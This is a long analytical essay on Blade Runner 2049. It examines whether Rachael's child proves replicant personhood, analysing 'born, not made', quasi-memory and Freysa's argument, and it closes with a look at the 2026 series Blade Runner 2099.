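# The Replicant Child in Blade Runner 2049: Reproduction as Proof of Personhood

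## The two films, the replicants and the hidden child

*Blade Runner 2049* is a 2017 science fiction film by Denis Villeneuve and the sequel to Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982), which Scott adapted from Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968). Both films take place in a decaying Los Angeles, the first in 2019 and the second thirty years later. Both concern replicants, bioengineered humans whom a company makes as adults and sells as labour. The sequel's plot follows from the discovery that a replicant named Rachael bore a child. Replicant rebels take the birth as proof that they are more than slaves. The police want to destroy every trace of it because they expect it to cause a war, and the manufacturer, Niander Wallace, wants the child so that he can learn to breed replicants instead of assembling them. All of them assume that the birth matters a great deal,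 but whether it should depends on what makes a being a person, a question philosophers and lawyers have long debated.

### What replicants are

The opening titles, as L0TUSS12 transcribes them in *Blade Runner 2049 Script*, a fan's transcript, describe replicants as "bioengineered humans" whose enhanced strength "made them ideal slave labor" in the colonies on other planets. Replicants bleed, and they leave bones, hair and DNA behind. Journalists tend to call them "androids", as the interviewer does in the Los Angeles Times' *Is Deckard a replicant?* (2017), which wrongly suggests metal and wiring. In the captions to the University of Auckland's *Blade Runner 2049*, a recording of a television broadcast, a police examiner named Coco examines a replicant's skeleton and finds that she died in childbirth. Her anatomy appears human to him, and only a serial number on the bone shows that she was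 a replicant. Botz-Bornstein (2021), in *Blade Runner 2049*, an article in the journal *Film and Philosophy*, describes the birth as inorganic life turning into organic life, but Rachael, the mother, was organic from the start.

Replicants differ from other people mainly in how they begin. They are made full-grown, with a serial number under one eye and implanted memories that keep them mentally stable. They also have owners. In one scene Wallace inspects a newly made woman as she shivers and sobs on the floor. He wishes her a happy birthday and stabs her to death while talking about production targets, and nobody in the room treats this as a crime.

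The law changes after each revolt. By 2019 the authorities have banned replicants from Earth after a mutiny in the colonies, and a special police squad, the blade runners, hunts down any who return. The police call the killing "retirement". The models of that period live for only four years. Their successors have open-ended lifespans and also rebel, and in 2022 a group of them sets off a nuclear weapon above the western United States. The pulse wipes most electronic records, an event known in the sequel as the Blackout. The authorities then ban the manufacture of replicants, and the original maker, the Tyrell Corporation, goes bankrupt. Wallace, who has grown rich on synthetic farming, buys what remains of the company and brings out a new line designed to obey. By 2049 these replicants are widespread, and some work as blade runners, killing the older models still in hiding.

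### The story of the child

Rachael first appears in the 1982 film as the assistant of Eldon Tyrell, the founder of the Tyrell Corporation. She is a replicant who believes she is human because Tyrell has given her his niece's memories. Rick Deckard, a blade runner, gives her the standard test for replicants, which provokes emotional reactions and looks for ones that differ from a human's. The test usually takes twenty or thirty questions, but Deckard needs more than a hundred to identify Rachael. The two fall in love and flee the city together at the end of the film.

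The sequel opens on K, short for his serial number KD6-3.7, a replicant of the obedient line who works for the Los Angeles police. He has come to a farm to kill Sapper Morton, an older replicant and former army medic who deserted after a colonial war. Before dying, Morton tells him that the new models put up with their work "because you've never seen a miracle". A footlocker buried under a dead tree on the farm holds a woman's bones, which someone has carefully cleaned and arranged. The soil shows that they have been there for thirty years. Coco finds a fracture through the hip bone, where the baby must have stuck, and fine notches from a scalpel. The cuts are clean, with no sign of a struggle. Someone, probably Morton, had performed an emergency caesarean.

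K's human superior, Lieutenant Joshi, sees at once what the serial number on the bone means. "The world is built on a wall," she tells him. "It separates kind." She orders him to erase everything, including the child. K takes the dead woman's hair to the Wallace Corporation, where a clerk can tell him only that Tyrell's company made her. The archive also holds a damaged recording of Deckard testing Rachael, from which K learns Deckard's name but not hers. The visit alerts Wallace, who sends Luv, his replicant assistant and enforcer, to find the child. She kills Coco and steals the bones.

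Back at the farm, K finds a date, 6-10-21, carved at the foot of the tree. He recognizes it from one of his implanted memories, in which he is a boy hiding a wooden toy horse from a gang of other boys. The same date is carved on the underside of the horse. Joi, the holographic companion he bought from the Wallace Corporation, suggests that he is the missing child. K searches the DNA records of children born that day and finds two with identical DNA, one for a girl and one for a boy. Both children passed through the same orphanage. According to the files, the girl died there of a genetic disorder and the boy disappeared.

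At the orphanage someone has torn out the pages for that year, but K recognises the furnace from his memory, reaches inside, and pulls out the horse. He then visits Ana Stelline, who designs memories for Wallace's replicants. She works in a sealed chamber because, she explains, her immune system is weak. The law forbids her to use real memories. She looks at K's memory and weeps. "Someone lived this, yes," she says. K wrongly assumes she means him, since he has the memory and has just found the toy, but her words could also describe anyone else who had once hidden the horse, including Stelline herself, who made the memory.

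K's conviction that he is the child upsets him so much that he fails the routine test the police use to check that their replicants feel nothing. He lies to Joshi that he has found the child and killed him, and she gives him forty-eight hours to recover. Radiation in the wood of the horse leads him to the ruins of Las Vegas, where Deckard lives alone. Deckard tells him the mother's name and explains that he left before the birth so that nobody could reach the child through him. Luv, who has murdered Joshi, tracks K there, destroys the device that holds Joi, and carries Deckard off to Wallace.

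The replicant underground rescues K. Its leader, Freysa, was at the birth and held Rachael as she died. K is startled when Freysa refers to the child as "she", and Freysa realizes he had hoped he was the child. "Rachael had a daughter," she tells him. K then works out that the memory of the horse is Ana Stelline's own and that Ana is the child.

Freysa wants K to kill Deckard before Wallace can make him talk. K rescues Deckard instead. He drowns Luv in the fight but is fatally wounded, and he lets the world believe that Deckard drowned too. K then brings Deckard to Ana's laboratory. Deckard goes in to meet his daughter, and K dies on the steps outside. According to Collider's account of the ending, Ana does not know who her parents are.

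### Why there was only one child

Rachael had one child, though some commentary gives her two. Botz-Bornstein writes that she "gave birth to twins", an understandable mistake because there are two DNA records, one for a boy and one for a girl. The records match throughout, so they cannot both be genuine. Identical twins are, with very rare exceptions, of the same sex, and a brother and sister born together are no more alike genetically than any other siblings. K immediately concludes that one record is a copy, although his reasoning, that two people cannot have identical DNA, is too strong, since identical twins come very close.

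Deckard later explains that he taught the underground how to scramble the records. Freysa says she saw one baby born, a girl, and dressed her in blue when it was time to send her away. When K protests that they had hidden a boy, she answers that this is "just a piece of the puzzle". The boy in the records was therefore a decoy. Anyone searching for the child would read that the girl was dead and look for a boy who had never existed, as K did. The film doesn't explain every step, but it is a reasonable guess that Ana lived at the orphanage disguised as the boy in the file.

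### What the screenwriters left open

No one in the film explains how Rachael could conceive. Wallace calls procreation "Tyrell's final trick" and says that Tyrell perfected it and then lost it; Tyrell died in the first film. The clerk who reads what is left of Rachael's record finds it "standard issue" and "unremarkable". Guides to the series usually class her as a Nexus-7, an experimental model that Tyrell built to bear children, but no character uses that name. Wallace has tried to make fertile replicants and failed, and even the stolen bones do not give him what he needs, so nobody knows whether any living replicant could do what Rachael did. Ana's illness is also uncertain. Collider suggests that it may have been a pretext for keeping her out of sight.

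The sequel also leaves open whether Deckard is a replicant. Wallace taunts him by suggesting that Tyrell arranged his meeting with Rachael and may have designed him to fall in love with her, then adds "if you were designed". Deckard replies only that he knows what is real. Scott has said in interviews that Deckard is a replicant, while Harrison Ford, who plays him in both films, has said that he thought of him as human. The sequel's two screenwriters decline to choose. "There is no answer," Michael Green told Thrillist in *The Writer of 'Blade Runner 2049' Answers Our Burning Questions* (2017), and Hampton Fancher, who also co-wrote the original, told the Los Angeles Times that the matter has "got to be up in the air". Ana is a hybrid of human and replicant, as Den of Geek's *The Blade Runner 2049 Screenwriters on Replicants, Sequels and More* points out, unless Deckard, her father, is a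 replicant too.

### Five terms

The characters talk of souls, slaves and miracles, often in the same breath, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some plainer words.

A being has **moral status** if it matters morally, to any degree, for its own sake. A dog has moral status because kicking it wrongs the dog itself, whereas kicking in a car door wrongs at most the car's owner.

**Personhood** is moral status equal to that of an ordinary adult human. Most people who think a dog matters morally would still rescue a stranger from a fire before rescuing the dog, so they grant the dog moral status without personhood.

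**Legal personhood** is the capacity to hold legal rights, which the law can grant or withhold by its own criteria. A company can own land and sue its neighbours, though nobody thinks it has feelings. K's position is roughly the reverse, because he thinks and grieves but his employers are allowed to have him killed if he fails a test.

A **criterion** of personhood is a property that makes something a person, or that something must have to be a person. If the ability to reason is what makes someone a person, then it is a criterion, and a being that cannot reason is not a person.

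**Evidence** of personhood is a sign of some other property, which is what makes someone a person. For example, a sensible answer to an unexpected question is evidence that the speaker can reason, but giving the answer doesn't make her a person, and she would be no less of one if she lost her voice.

Birth could serve as a criterion of personhood or as evidence of it. As a criterion, it would exclude K, whatever he feels or does, because a company made him. As evidence, it might point to something that K also has, but someone would then have to explain what that is and why a pregnancy reveals it better than his conduct does. The excitement over the miracle also tends to hide differences among the characters. Rachael was made and gave birth. Ana was born, and nobody in the film asks whether she could have children. K, Freysa and Luv were made, like the millions of replicants Wallace has manufactured,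 and there is no sign that any of them could conceive. It is therefore an open question what the birth proves, if anything, and about whom.

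## What "born, not made" can mean

After K pulls the wooden horse out of the orphanage furnace, Joi tells him that he was "born, not made". She treats this as a single fact, which does no harm with ordinary people because several facts usually go together for them. Nearly everyone who was born also has parents and had a childhood. Nobody built them for a job, and most can have children at some point in their lives. In *Blade Runner 2049*, some of these facts can be true of a character without the others, so an argument that starts from one can easily end with another.

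### Five properties

"Born" most literally means gestated and delivered. A health-law scholar interviewed in Philosophy News' *Recently Published Book Spotlight Biotechnology Gestation and the Law* describes gestation as the process that supports the creation and development of a new human baby from conception to birth.

"Born" can also mean having parents and, through them, a lineage. When Deckard remarks that Wallace has no children, Wallace replies that he has "millions". Noll and Hubbard-Mattix, in *Should Humans Dream of Designer Babies?*, a chapter on the film and bioethics, reject the claim, arguing that a maker is not a replicant's parent unless he uses his own genetic material. It is less clear whether replicants have any lineage. Heersmink and McCarroll, in *The best memories*, a chapter on memory and identity in the film, hold that replicants have no human evolutionary lineage.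 But on Noll and Hubbard-Mattix's reading, the company makes each replicant from human DNA, which would give K human ancestors of a sort, even without an identifiable mother or father. The film never explains where the DNA came from. Ana's history also complicates the idea of a parent. She tells K that her parents had passes to leave Earth before she fell ill, so unless this is a cover story, someone other than Rachael or Deckard raised her.

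A being either lived through childhood or did not. Fortin (2024) notes in *Blade Runner's Replicant Humanity* that replicants start as fully formed adults. When Joshi asks K for a memory from when he was a kid, he says it feels strange to share one "considering I was never a child".

"Born, not made" can also mean that nobody made the being to serve someone else's purpose. Luv, selling replicants to a drilling company, advises the client not to waste money on intelligence, attachment or appeal. The client gets workers designed for a drill site, and nobody asks what would be good for the workers. This goes further than choosing a child's traits, because parents who picked an embryo for its eye colour, perhaps foolishly, need not have any use for the child in mind.

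Reproductive capacity is the ability to bear or father a child. In *Objects of Desire and Biopower in Blade Runner 2049*, Ferrier distinguishes it from having been born and notes the odd result that someone who never had a childhood could give birth to someone who will have one.

### The characters compared

The table below compares six characters and an ordinary infertile human on the five properties. One of the six, not yet discussed, is a new replicant with Rachael's face and voice, whom Wallace offers to Deckard to make him talk. Deckard says that Rachael's eyes were green, and Luv shoots the duplicate in the head.

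| | Gestated and delivered | Has parents | Had a childhood | Not designed for a purpose | Can have children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rachael | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unknown |
| K | No | No | No, but remembers part of Ana's | No | Apparently not |
| Luv | No | No | No | No | Apparently not |
| Duplicate Rachael | No | No | No | No | Apparently not |
| Joi | No | No | No | No | No |
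| Infertile human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the test of personhood were having been born, the infertile human would pass, but he would fail if it were the ability to have children. Rachael's results would be the reverse. Ana passes the first test, and nobody in the film knows whether she would pass the second. So the bones under the tree support the claims that one replicant could conceive and carry a child and that one person with a replicant mother was born. Neither claim changes K's row or Luv's.

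Heersmink and McCarroll write that Ana matters to the story because she means that replicants "have the potential to become human". That could be true of replicants' descendants, but not of K. On the same account, he isn't human because nobody gave birth to him and he has no human lineage, and he can't change how he began. Heersmink and McCarroll do think the film presents replicants as persons, because replicants are conscious, self-aware and able to act, but none of these is among the five properties.

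The first three columns, though, match in every row. Everyone in the film who was gestated also has parents and had a childhood, so we need cases from outside the film to separate those properties. A baby who dies an hour after birth was gestated and delivered and had parents, but had almost no childhood. If engineers built an artificial womb that worked from conception, children born from it could have parents and an ordinary upbringing even though no woman had carried them.

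Ana's entry in the fourth column is "probably" because of Wallace. When he taunts Deckard about his first meeting with Rachael, he ends by claiming that Tyrell planned it "all to make that single perfect specimen". If he is right, the one person the rebels revere for having been born was also the planned output of an engineering project. Wallace offers no proof, and he is trying to unsettle a prisoner. But his suggestion makes sense, which is enough to show that a being could be both born and designed.

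Ferrier distinguishes reproducing replicants, in the sense of copying them, from replicants procreating. Wallace can make a duplicate of Rachael, but he still cannot breed replicants, and the duplicate gives him no way to do it. If he grew her from the DNA in the stolen bones, she would be as closely related to Ana as a mother is to her daughter, though she had never carried or met her.

### A childhood memory without a childhood

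K has a true memory of a childhood, which normally comes only from having had one. His memory fits what Sydney Shoemaker and Derek Parfit called a "quasi-memory", or q-memory. They introduced the term to deal with a problem in the theory that memory makes someone the same person over time. If remembering an event already implies that it happened to you, the theory assumes the identity it is meant to explain. Having a q-memory of an event doesn't imply that it happened to you. According to Conscious Entities, a site on the philosophy of mind, a q-memory must derive from an experience that somebody had and must have reached the person who now has it by a suitable causal route. This excludes vivid delusions and images that match someone else's memory only by coincidence.

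K's memory of the horse meets the first condition and arguably meets the second. Ana hid the horse, remembered hiding it, and made the memory into an implant that was given to K. Heersmink and McCarroll therefore call the memory true in one way and false in another, because the event happened to Ana, not to K. Rachael similarly remembers the childhood of Tyrell's niece, and IAI's *Who Is Rachael?*, an essay on personal identity, recommends her to philosophy teachers as the personification of q-memory.

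K's mistake is to infer "this childhood was mine" from "this childhood happened". Everything else he hopes for, including having a mother, depends on that inference. Rachael makes much the same mistake in the first film with a photograph of a woman she believes is her mother. Parker-Flynn, in *Joe and the 'Real' Girls*, quotes the critic Elissa Marder's remark that the woman is no more Rachael's mother "than she is anyone else's".

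### "Of woman born"

The idea that K might be the child comes from Joi. While he is searching the DNA archive, she imagines who he might be: "A child, of woman born, pushed into the world, wanted, loved." The first half describes gestation and delivery, and it implies a mother. Joi doesn't mention growing up or being able to have children. The phrase "of woman born" is best known from *Macbeth*, where witches promise the king that no man of woman born can harm him. The man who kills him was cut from his mother's womb. Ana was also delivered by caesarean, so by the play's standard she wouldn't count as born of woman. Nobody in the film would accept that, and they would be right, because it is hard to see what a caesarean could change about the child.

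"Wanted, loved" is harder to place because it names none of the five properties. The nearest is having parents, in the sense of people who care for a child. It also contrasts with design, since the police want K only for what he can do. But many children are born unwanted, and the film shows a hall full of them. At the orphanage where Ana once lived, children strip nickel out of scrap for colonial ships. The man in charge, who sells them, offers K his pick and explains that work "moulds them into a child worth having". As far as anyone knows, all of these children were born. Joi conflates how a child arrives with how people treat it afterwards, and K, who has had neither a mother nor much kindness, has good reason not to notice.

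She does it again when she names him. A real boy needs a real name, she says, and his mother would have given him one, so she calls him Joe. Parker-Flynn points out how close the name is to her own. Names matter in this world, and Deckard refuses to accept K's serial number as one. But a replicant can have a name without having a mother. Wallace named Luv, and K tells her when they meet that she must be special. Later a giant advertisement for Joi tells K that he looks like "a good Joe", which suggests that the name came with the product. In *The Writer of 'Blade Runner 2049' Answers Our Burning Questions*, Michael Green leaves open whether K's Joi is good programming that reflects his fantasies or has become something more. Either way, what she says is poor evidence about his origin, since she knows only what he has told her about it.

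### From inorganic to organic

Botz-Bornstein instead sees the miracle as inorganic life becoming organic. In his reading, the film as a whole raises the questions of whether machines can become organic and whether a human being is more than the sum of its parts. He also thinks the film links the organic with the real, in that real humans and real memories belong to some larger whole.

Taken literally, this doesn't fit replicants, who are flesh and blood before any of them conceives. Even Ferrier, who uses "robot" and "android" loosely, says that they are largely organic beings rather than machines in the strict sense. Pregnancy makes the difficulty worse for Botz-Bornstein, because Rachael needed living tissue to conceive. Having a child therefore can't have changed what she was made of.

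Joi, unlike the replicants, isn't organic. As K scrolls through genetic records in the archive, she observes that his alphabet has four symbols, A, C, T and G, while hers has only two, one and zero. In this respect, K is like the humans and Joi is not. People who despise replicants talk as if they were inorganic too, and one of them calls K a "tinplate soldier". An interpreter who treats Rachael as inorganic unintentionally takes this insult literally.

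The reading is stronger if "organic" refers to how something comes about. A tree grows from another tree, while a car is put together from parts, and Wallace talks of replicants being "assembled". In this sense Ana is organic because she grew from her parents and then grew up. Her memory of the horse is organic because it connects to the rest of her life, whereas K has the same memory detached from its context. This is a fair point about the film, but it concerns having parents and a childhood, and it doesn't require dead matter to become living.

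Aleteia (2017), a Catholic outlet, also calls replicants synthetic but disagrees with Botz-Bornstein about what the miracle is. It argues that the real miracle is conception and the growth of a new life in a replicant's womb, with birth only as the climax. This is closer to what startles the characters, since Wallace already brings new replicants into the world every day.

### The woman in the sack

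The film shows one of these arrivals when Wallace kills a newly made woman. She drops feet first out of a plastic sack onto the floor and coughs as she takes what Christ and Pop Culture, a site for Christian criticism, calls her "first breaths". Wallace has just asked Luv whether she can at least pronounce "a child is born". He calls the woman's womb a barren pasture and cuts her open across it. He kills her because she can't have children, within minutes of something that looks very much like her birth.

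The end of the process closely resembles a birth. A body that depended on an enclosure leaves it and begins to breathe, roughly as in a delivery room, and Noll and Hubbard-Mattix call the place a "birthing room" and the woman a newborn. It is less clear whether what came before was gestation. The health-law definition starts gestation at conception, and the film doesn't show a conception or indicate how long she spent in the sack or whether she grew there. No mother carried her, and she comes out an adult.

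Noll and Hubbard-Mattix still place replicants among designer babies, on the grounds that IVF and artificial wombs are already among the real or imagined ways to have a child. If they are right, K may have been born too, and his guess that to be born is to have a soul would cover him and every other replicant who came out of a sack. Anyone who wants to exclude him has to say what birth requires that the sack lacks. If it requires a woman's body, that also excludes any future child from an artificial womb, even one with two parents waiting beside the machine. If it requires parents or a childhood, then the delivery, which everyone in the film calls a miracle, is not what makes someone count as born.

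## The rebels' argument from the child

Four characters in *Blade Runner 2049* try to explain why Rachael's pregnancy matters. Sapper Morton calls it a miracle, K connects it with having a soul, Lieutenant Joshi expects it to start a war, and Freysa takes it to mean that replicants are their own masters. Only Freysa comes close to giving an argument, and her words allow several readings, some much easier to defend than others.

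### A miracle, a soul and a wall

Sapper mentions the miracle shortly before K kills him. In an exchange that Bright Lights Film Journal quotes, he asks K how it feels to kill his own kind, and K answers that his own kind don't run and that only older models do. Sapper then tells him that the new models accept their situation because they have never seen a miracle. He is talking about what replicants will put up with once they know that something else is possible, and he neither explains what he saw nor claims any rights because of it.

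Calling the birth a miracle makes it harder to draw conclusions about other replicants from it, because a miracle is an exception to what usually happens. Frequent births would not have amazed Sapper, but they would have given Freysa far better grounds for generalizing about replicants. Calling it a miracle also leaves out the mother, Rachael. Nobody in the film asks whether she wanted a child. In Real Life's *Immaculate Contraption*, Sasha Geffen compares Sapper's language to that of a pro-life advocate and notes that Rachael never gets to agree or disagree with him.

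When Joshi orders K to erase the child, he tells her that he has never retired anything that was born. She asks what difference it makes, and he guesses that to be born is to have a soul. Joshi asks if he is refusing, and K says he wasn't aware that he could. As he leaves, she remarks that he has been getting on fine without a soul.

Joshi probably means her remark kindly, or at least as a joke, but it damages K's idea more than an argument would have. She agrees that he has no soul but thinks he lacks nothing he needs. K investigates, makes conversation and hesitates to kill a child. If he can do all this without a soul, it is hard to see what a soul adds, and if he can't, he already has one even though nobody gave birth to him. A religious believer could answer that a soul matters before God and after death, and that police work doesn't test for one. But then K can't tell from anything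 he knows about himself that he lacks one.

Joshi's concern is public order. The world rests on a wall between kinds, she tells K, and "Tell either side there's no wall – you bought a war", or else a slaughter. She is predicting how people would react to news of the birth. She never claims that the wall is in the right place, and she could give the same order even if she privately believed that replicants had always been the equals of humans. Her alarm is good evidence that both sides would take the birth as proof of something, but not that they would be right, since people have also gone to war over false beliefs.

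### Freysa's argument, step by step

Freysa tells K that she knew the baby meant replicants were more than slaves. If a baby can come from one of them, she says, they are their own masters. She doesn't fill in the steps, but the argument she seems to have in mind runs roughly like this:

1. What is born is not a product.
2. The child was born of one of us.
3. Parent and child are of one kind.
4. So we are not products.

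The first two premises establish only that the child is not a product. The third is meant to extend this result to Rachael, and then to every other replicant, but it needs two further assumptions. One is that either all members of a kind are products or none are, so a single exception shows that none are. The other is that Freysa, K and Luv are the same kind as Rachael. K has already denied something close to this, when he told Sapper that the older models were not his own kind. Rachael may also have been the only replicant able to conceive, in which case she differs from the rest by more than her model number.

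The word "product" is also ambiguous. If it means something manufactured, the first premise is close to true by definition, but the conclusion is false, because a company did manufacture Freysa and she knows it. If it means something that people may rightly own and sell, the conclusion is the one Freysa wants, but the first premise is no longer obvious. A calf is born, and most farmers see nothing wrong with selling it. The law in the United States once allowed slave-owners to hold people from birth, which is the precedent Wallace would be following if he bred replicants. The argument looks convincing only when "product" means "manufactured" in the premise and "rightful property" in the conclusion.

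Freysa could narrow the first premise and say that nobody may own the child of a person. This is much more plausible than the same claim about everything that is born. But it would protect Ana only if Rachael or Deckard was a person, and it would not help Rachael unless she was already a person, which is what the argument was supposed to establish about replicants.

If parent and child are always of one kind, as the third premise holds, then Deckard and Rachael are both the same kind as Ana. If Deckard is human, humans and replicants are a single kind, and Joshi's wall has nothing to separate. If he is a replicant, the birth shows that two replicants can have a child, and a defender of the wall could accept that and still keep the wall. The screenwriters declined to settle what Deckard is, so they also left open how much the premise would prove. Bright Lights Film Journal describes the child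 as a crossbreed, half human and half replicant, which amounts to rejecting the premise. Biologists and philosophers disagree about what makes two beings the same kind, and Freysa offers no view on the question.

### Birth as a criterion

K's guess makes birth a criterion of personhood, which would exclude K himself. Freysa can't mean this, because everyone she includes in "us" was made in a factory. If birth were the criterion, the rebels would be about to fight a war for replicants who don't meet it.

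Being able to give birth is no better as a criterion, since it would include Rachael but still exclude K, along with infertile humans. The rebels could reply that a replicant counts because some member of its kind could give birth, even if that replicant can't. On this kind-based account, individuals get their status from the kind they belong to. The account at least covers everyone the rebels mean by "we". But it depends entirely on the claim that K and Rachael are of one kind, and it doesn't explain why childbearing should give a kind that status.

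### Birth as evidence

Freysa says the baby "meant" that replicants were more than slaves, and people often use "mean" for evidence, as in "smoke means fire." Reading the birth as evidence of personhood avoids the main fault of using reproduction as the criterion, because a birth to one replicant can be evidence about others.

The birth shows that one replicant's body was enough like a human's to conceive a child and carry it almost to delivery. But few people in 2049 can have doubted that replicants had human-like bodies, since they bleed like anyone else. People doubted, or pretended to doubt, that replicants had any inner life that deserved consideration.

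The birth is weak evidence that replicants have thoughts and feelings rather than merely imitating people who do. An observation supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that it would be more likely if the first were true. Pregnancy doesn't require the mother to think or feel anything in particular, so a replicant with a working womb would be about equally likely to become pregnant on either hypothesis. Someone who gave replicant minds a one in four chance before hearing of the birth should still give them about one in four afterwards. The care with which someone cleaned and arranged Rachael's bones should persuade a doubter more, because we would expect it from a person in mourning but have no reason to expect it from a machine that had finished its task.

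The birth could be stronger evidence for someone who falsely believes that replicants are mechanical under the skin. Engadget's *'Blade Runner 2049' dives deeper on AI to transcend the original* argues that people can easily persuade themselves that replicants are soulless robots as long as they are merely manufactured, but that a replicant who can be born and grow up naturally makes people think harder. This is a believable account of how minds change. It also raises the question of what people had been ignoring when they persuaded themselves.

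### What the child adds to suffering and love

Replicants openly suffer, love and reason long before K finds the bones. Roy Batty, who leads the fugitives in the first film, demands a longer life from Tyrell. Rachael weeps when she learns what she is. Sapper deserts after a war and takes up farming. If any of this gives a being a claim not to be owned, replicants already had that claim, and the child adds nothing to it. If none of it does, it is hard to see how a pregnancy could. In Real Life, Geffen asks why birth should be the trigger for rebellion "and not pain or suffering or even boredom with their labor".

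The question is a little unfair as a description of the plot. Replicants had mutinied before Ana was born, and those who caused the Blackout were trying to destroy the records that people used to hunt them. They did not need a miracle to see that they were badly treated. Geffen describes the underground as new-generation replicants who were docile until they heard about the birth, but Freysa attended the birth herself, years before Wallace sold any obedient models. Geffen's description fits K better. He knows what he is and what his work involves, but he starts to disobey only after he learns of the child.

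The rebels can reply that everyone had seen replicants suffer and it had changed nothing. Owners could put a replicant's tears down to programming, and the police even built a test to catch replicants whose feelings showed. A birth is harder to dismiss as programming, because nobody at the Wallace Corporation programmed it or knows how to. So the child may take an excuse away from people who already had enough reason to free replicants. This is a coherent strategy, and one that campaigners often need.

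There are two reasons to doubt that the rebels' appeal to the child would work. Joshi understands what the birth implies and still wants the child dead. People who want to own replicants could also easily find another excuse. They could call Rachael a freak because nobody has made another like her, or claim that Ana gets her humanity from her father. If the appeal did succeed, it would teach people to look for the wrong evidence of personhood. A court that freed replicants because one of them had given birth might reasonably ask whether each of the others could do the same.

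### The child as a symbol

Freysa isn't surprised that K hoped he was the child. She tells him that all of them wish it had been them, and that this is why they believe. Such a wish has no bearing on whether an argument is sound, but it can matter a great deal to a movement, so her words support reading the child as a symbol. She plans to show Ana to the world when the time comes, and Engadget accordingly calls the child a "savior".

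The child can work as a symbol even if the argument behind it is bad. Replicants differ in model, lifespan and built-in obedience, and they have little in common apart from their makers. K looks down on those who run. But each of them can imagine being the child. The rebels also call themselves "more human than human", which, as Real Life points out, was the Tyrell Corporation's advertising slogan. The company that sold them also designed the pregnancy, which they have taken over in much the same way as the slogan.

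But a symbol proves nothing to people who don't already share the cause, and it can frighten them into violence. Joshi expected trouble from both humans and replicants. The symbol here is also a living woman who has not agreed to be the revolt's figurehead, and her work making memories for Wallace's replicants helps prevent that revolt. According to Film Colossus, Freysa justifies her order to kill Deckard by telling K that dying for the right cause is "the most human thing we can do". This justification is hard to reconcile with her reverence for the birth, because any replicant can die for a cause, whether born or made. K later does so, though not in the way Freysa had in mind.

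### Independence from the factory

Freysa's most important phrase, about being their own masters, fits best with a claim about independence. Until Ana was born, new replicants could exist only if humans chose to make them. When the authorities banned manufacture after the Blackout, they were in effect deciding that the replicants then alive would be the last. A people that can have children is much harder to abolish. This reading also makes better sense of the word "can" in Freysa's remark, because a single birth is enough to show that replicants can reproduce.

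One birth isn't enough to show that the rebels can reproduce, and they know no better than Wallace how Rachael conceived. To sustain their population without the factory, replicants would need many births in every generation. The rebels can only hope that someone might learn to repeat Rachael's.

Even if replicants learned to breed, they would not be free if somebody else owned them and their children, which is exactly what Wallace wants. In Real Life, Geffen asks what kind of liberation the oppressor and the oppressed could both be pursuing, and suggests that the difference may lie in what happens after the birth. Free parents could give their children real memories, while captive parents would watch theirs being trained for work. That seems right, but it means freedom has to come from something other than the pregnancy. Geffen also mentions a more direct route, in which the replicants could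 organize, take over the Wallace Corporation and run the existing factory themselves.

Independence in this sense is a matter of power and has no direct bearing on personhood. Bacteria reproduce without anyone's permission, but they aren't persons. A man who would die without his pacemaker depends on the company that makes it, and he is still a person. Independence would let replicants defend their rights, which is a good reason to want it, but it couldn't explain why they have those rights.

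### Replicants in power

In the television series *Blade Runner 2099*, which Prime Video released on 25 November 2026, replicants have taken the more direct route by winning a war against humans. The series is set in Los Angeles fifty years after K's death. Replicants now rule the city, and a squad of replicant blade runners hunts humans who resist. Cora, a human fugitive, joins the squad by posing as a replicant. Her partner is Olwen, a replicant close to the end of her lifespan.

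According to the written summary that opens the series, quoted in *Blade Runner 2099 ending explained* (Knight, 2026), the Nexus-9s, K's own supposedly obedient line, overthrew their creators "in the chaos" as the environment deteriorated. The summary doesn't mention a child. The war takes place off screen because the creator and showrunner, Silka Luisa, felt that she had seen robot revolutions before (Mathai, 2026, *Why Blade Runner 2099 Skipped Over The Replicant Uprising*). Ana could have led Freysa's army in the missing decades, but viewers get no sign of it. In an interview reported in *Blade Runner 2099 creator explains the real reason replicants finally turned* (Ghosh, 2026), Luisa cites a hundred years of mistreatment to explain why the victors don't treat humans kindly.

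Luisa seems to have avoided Ana's story on purpose. She says in the Los Angeles Times' *In 'Blade Runner 2099,' Michelle Yeoh and Hunter Schafer find connection* (2026) that she was "very cautious about not touching '2049' too much". In CinemaBlend's *What Happened To Harrison Ford’s Deckard After Blade Runner 2049?*, an interviewer asked her what had become of Ana and Deckard, and she said she had never asked Michael Green, who co-wrote the film. The same article says the series makes no direct references to the films, which is slightly too strong, since Knight reports that a nightclub owner in the series turns out to have been the model for Joi. The published recaps and interviews mention no pregnant replicant and include no comment from Luisa on replicant fertility. The one hint to the contrary is a headline, Winter Is Coming's *Blade Runner 2099 quietly pays off the Ryan Gosling movie’s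 biggest twist* (2026), and that twist may or may not be the birth.

New replicants still come from a facility. In TVLine's *Blade Runner 2099 Finale Recap*, a renegade named Julius bombs the replicants' birthing centre in Los Angeles and steals the genetic blueprint of the Nexus-1, the original model, which has no fixed lifespan. Maxwell, in *‘Blade Runner 2099’ Changes Everything About Roy Batty’s Fate*, sets the raid in the abandoned Tyrell headquarters. TVLine's version fits better with the finale, in which Cora's brother Elias claims responsibility on air for the attack on the birthing centre. In both accounts, Julius makes replicants with a machine, and TVLine describes one emerging from a bag, as Wallace's replicants did.

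The series counts heavily against the independence reading. Freysa reasoned that if a replicant could have a baby, replicants were their own masters. In the series, replicants now rule themselves and everyone else, as far as anyone can tell without having had any babies. Controlling the place where replicants are made has been enough to give them this power.

Decades after the revolution, replicants still aren't fully independent. Olwen has eight days left to live at the outset, according to Maxwell, because the replicants who rule Los Angeles still have the limited lifespans their makers gave them. The secret of longer life is in a recorded memory of Tyrell's. One of the people searching for it is an executive of a revived Tyrell Corporation who, in TVLine's account, wants to sell the upgrade to replicants who can pay. Freysa was right to see danger in depending on a manufacturer's design,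 but being able to bear children wouldn't have extended Olwen's life.

The series also has a replicant mother, Helena, who was made as one of a pair with Julius. She is living alone on an island when Cora and Elias arrive as children fleeing the war. She takes them in and, according to The Cinemaholic's *Blade Runner 2099*, becomes the only mother they remember. They learn she was a replicant only long after Julius has killed her. "If we couldn't tell the difference, then there isn't one," Cora tells her brother. Bleeding Cool's *Blade Runner 2099 Showrunner on Human-Replicant Future Post-Finale* calls Elias a replicant, but this is probably a mistake, because he speaks for humans against replicants in TVLine's recap and no other source calls him a replicant.

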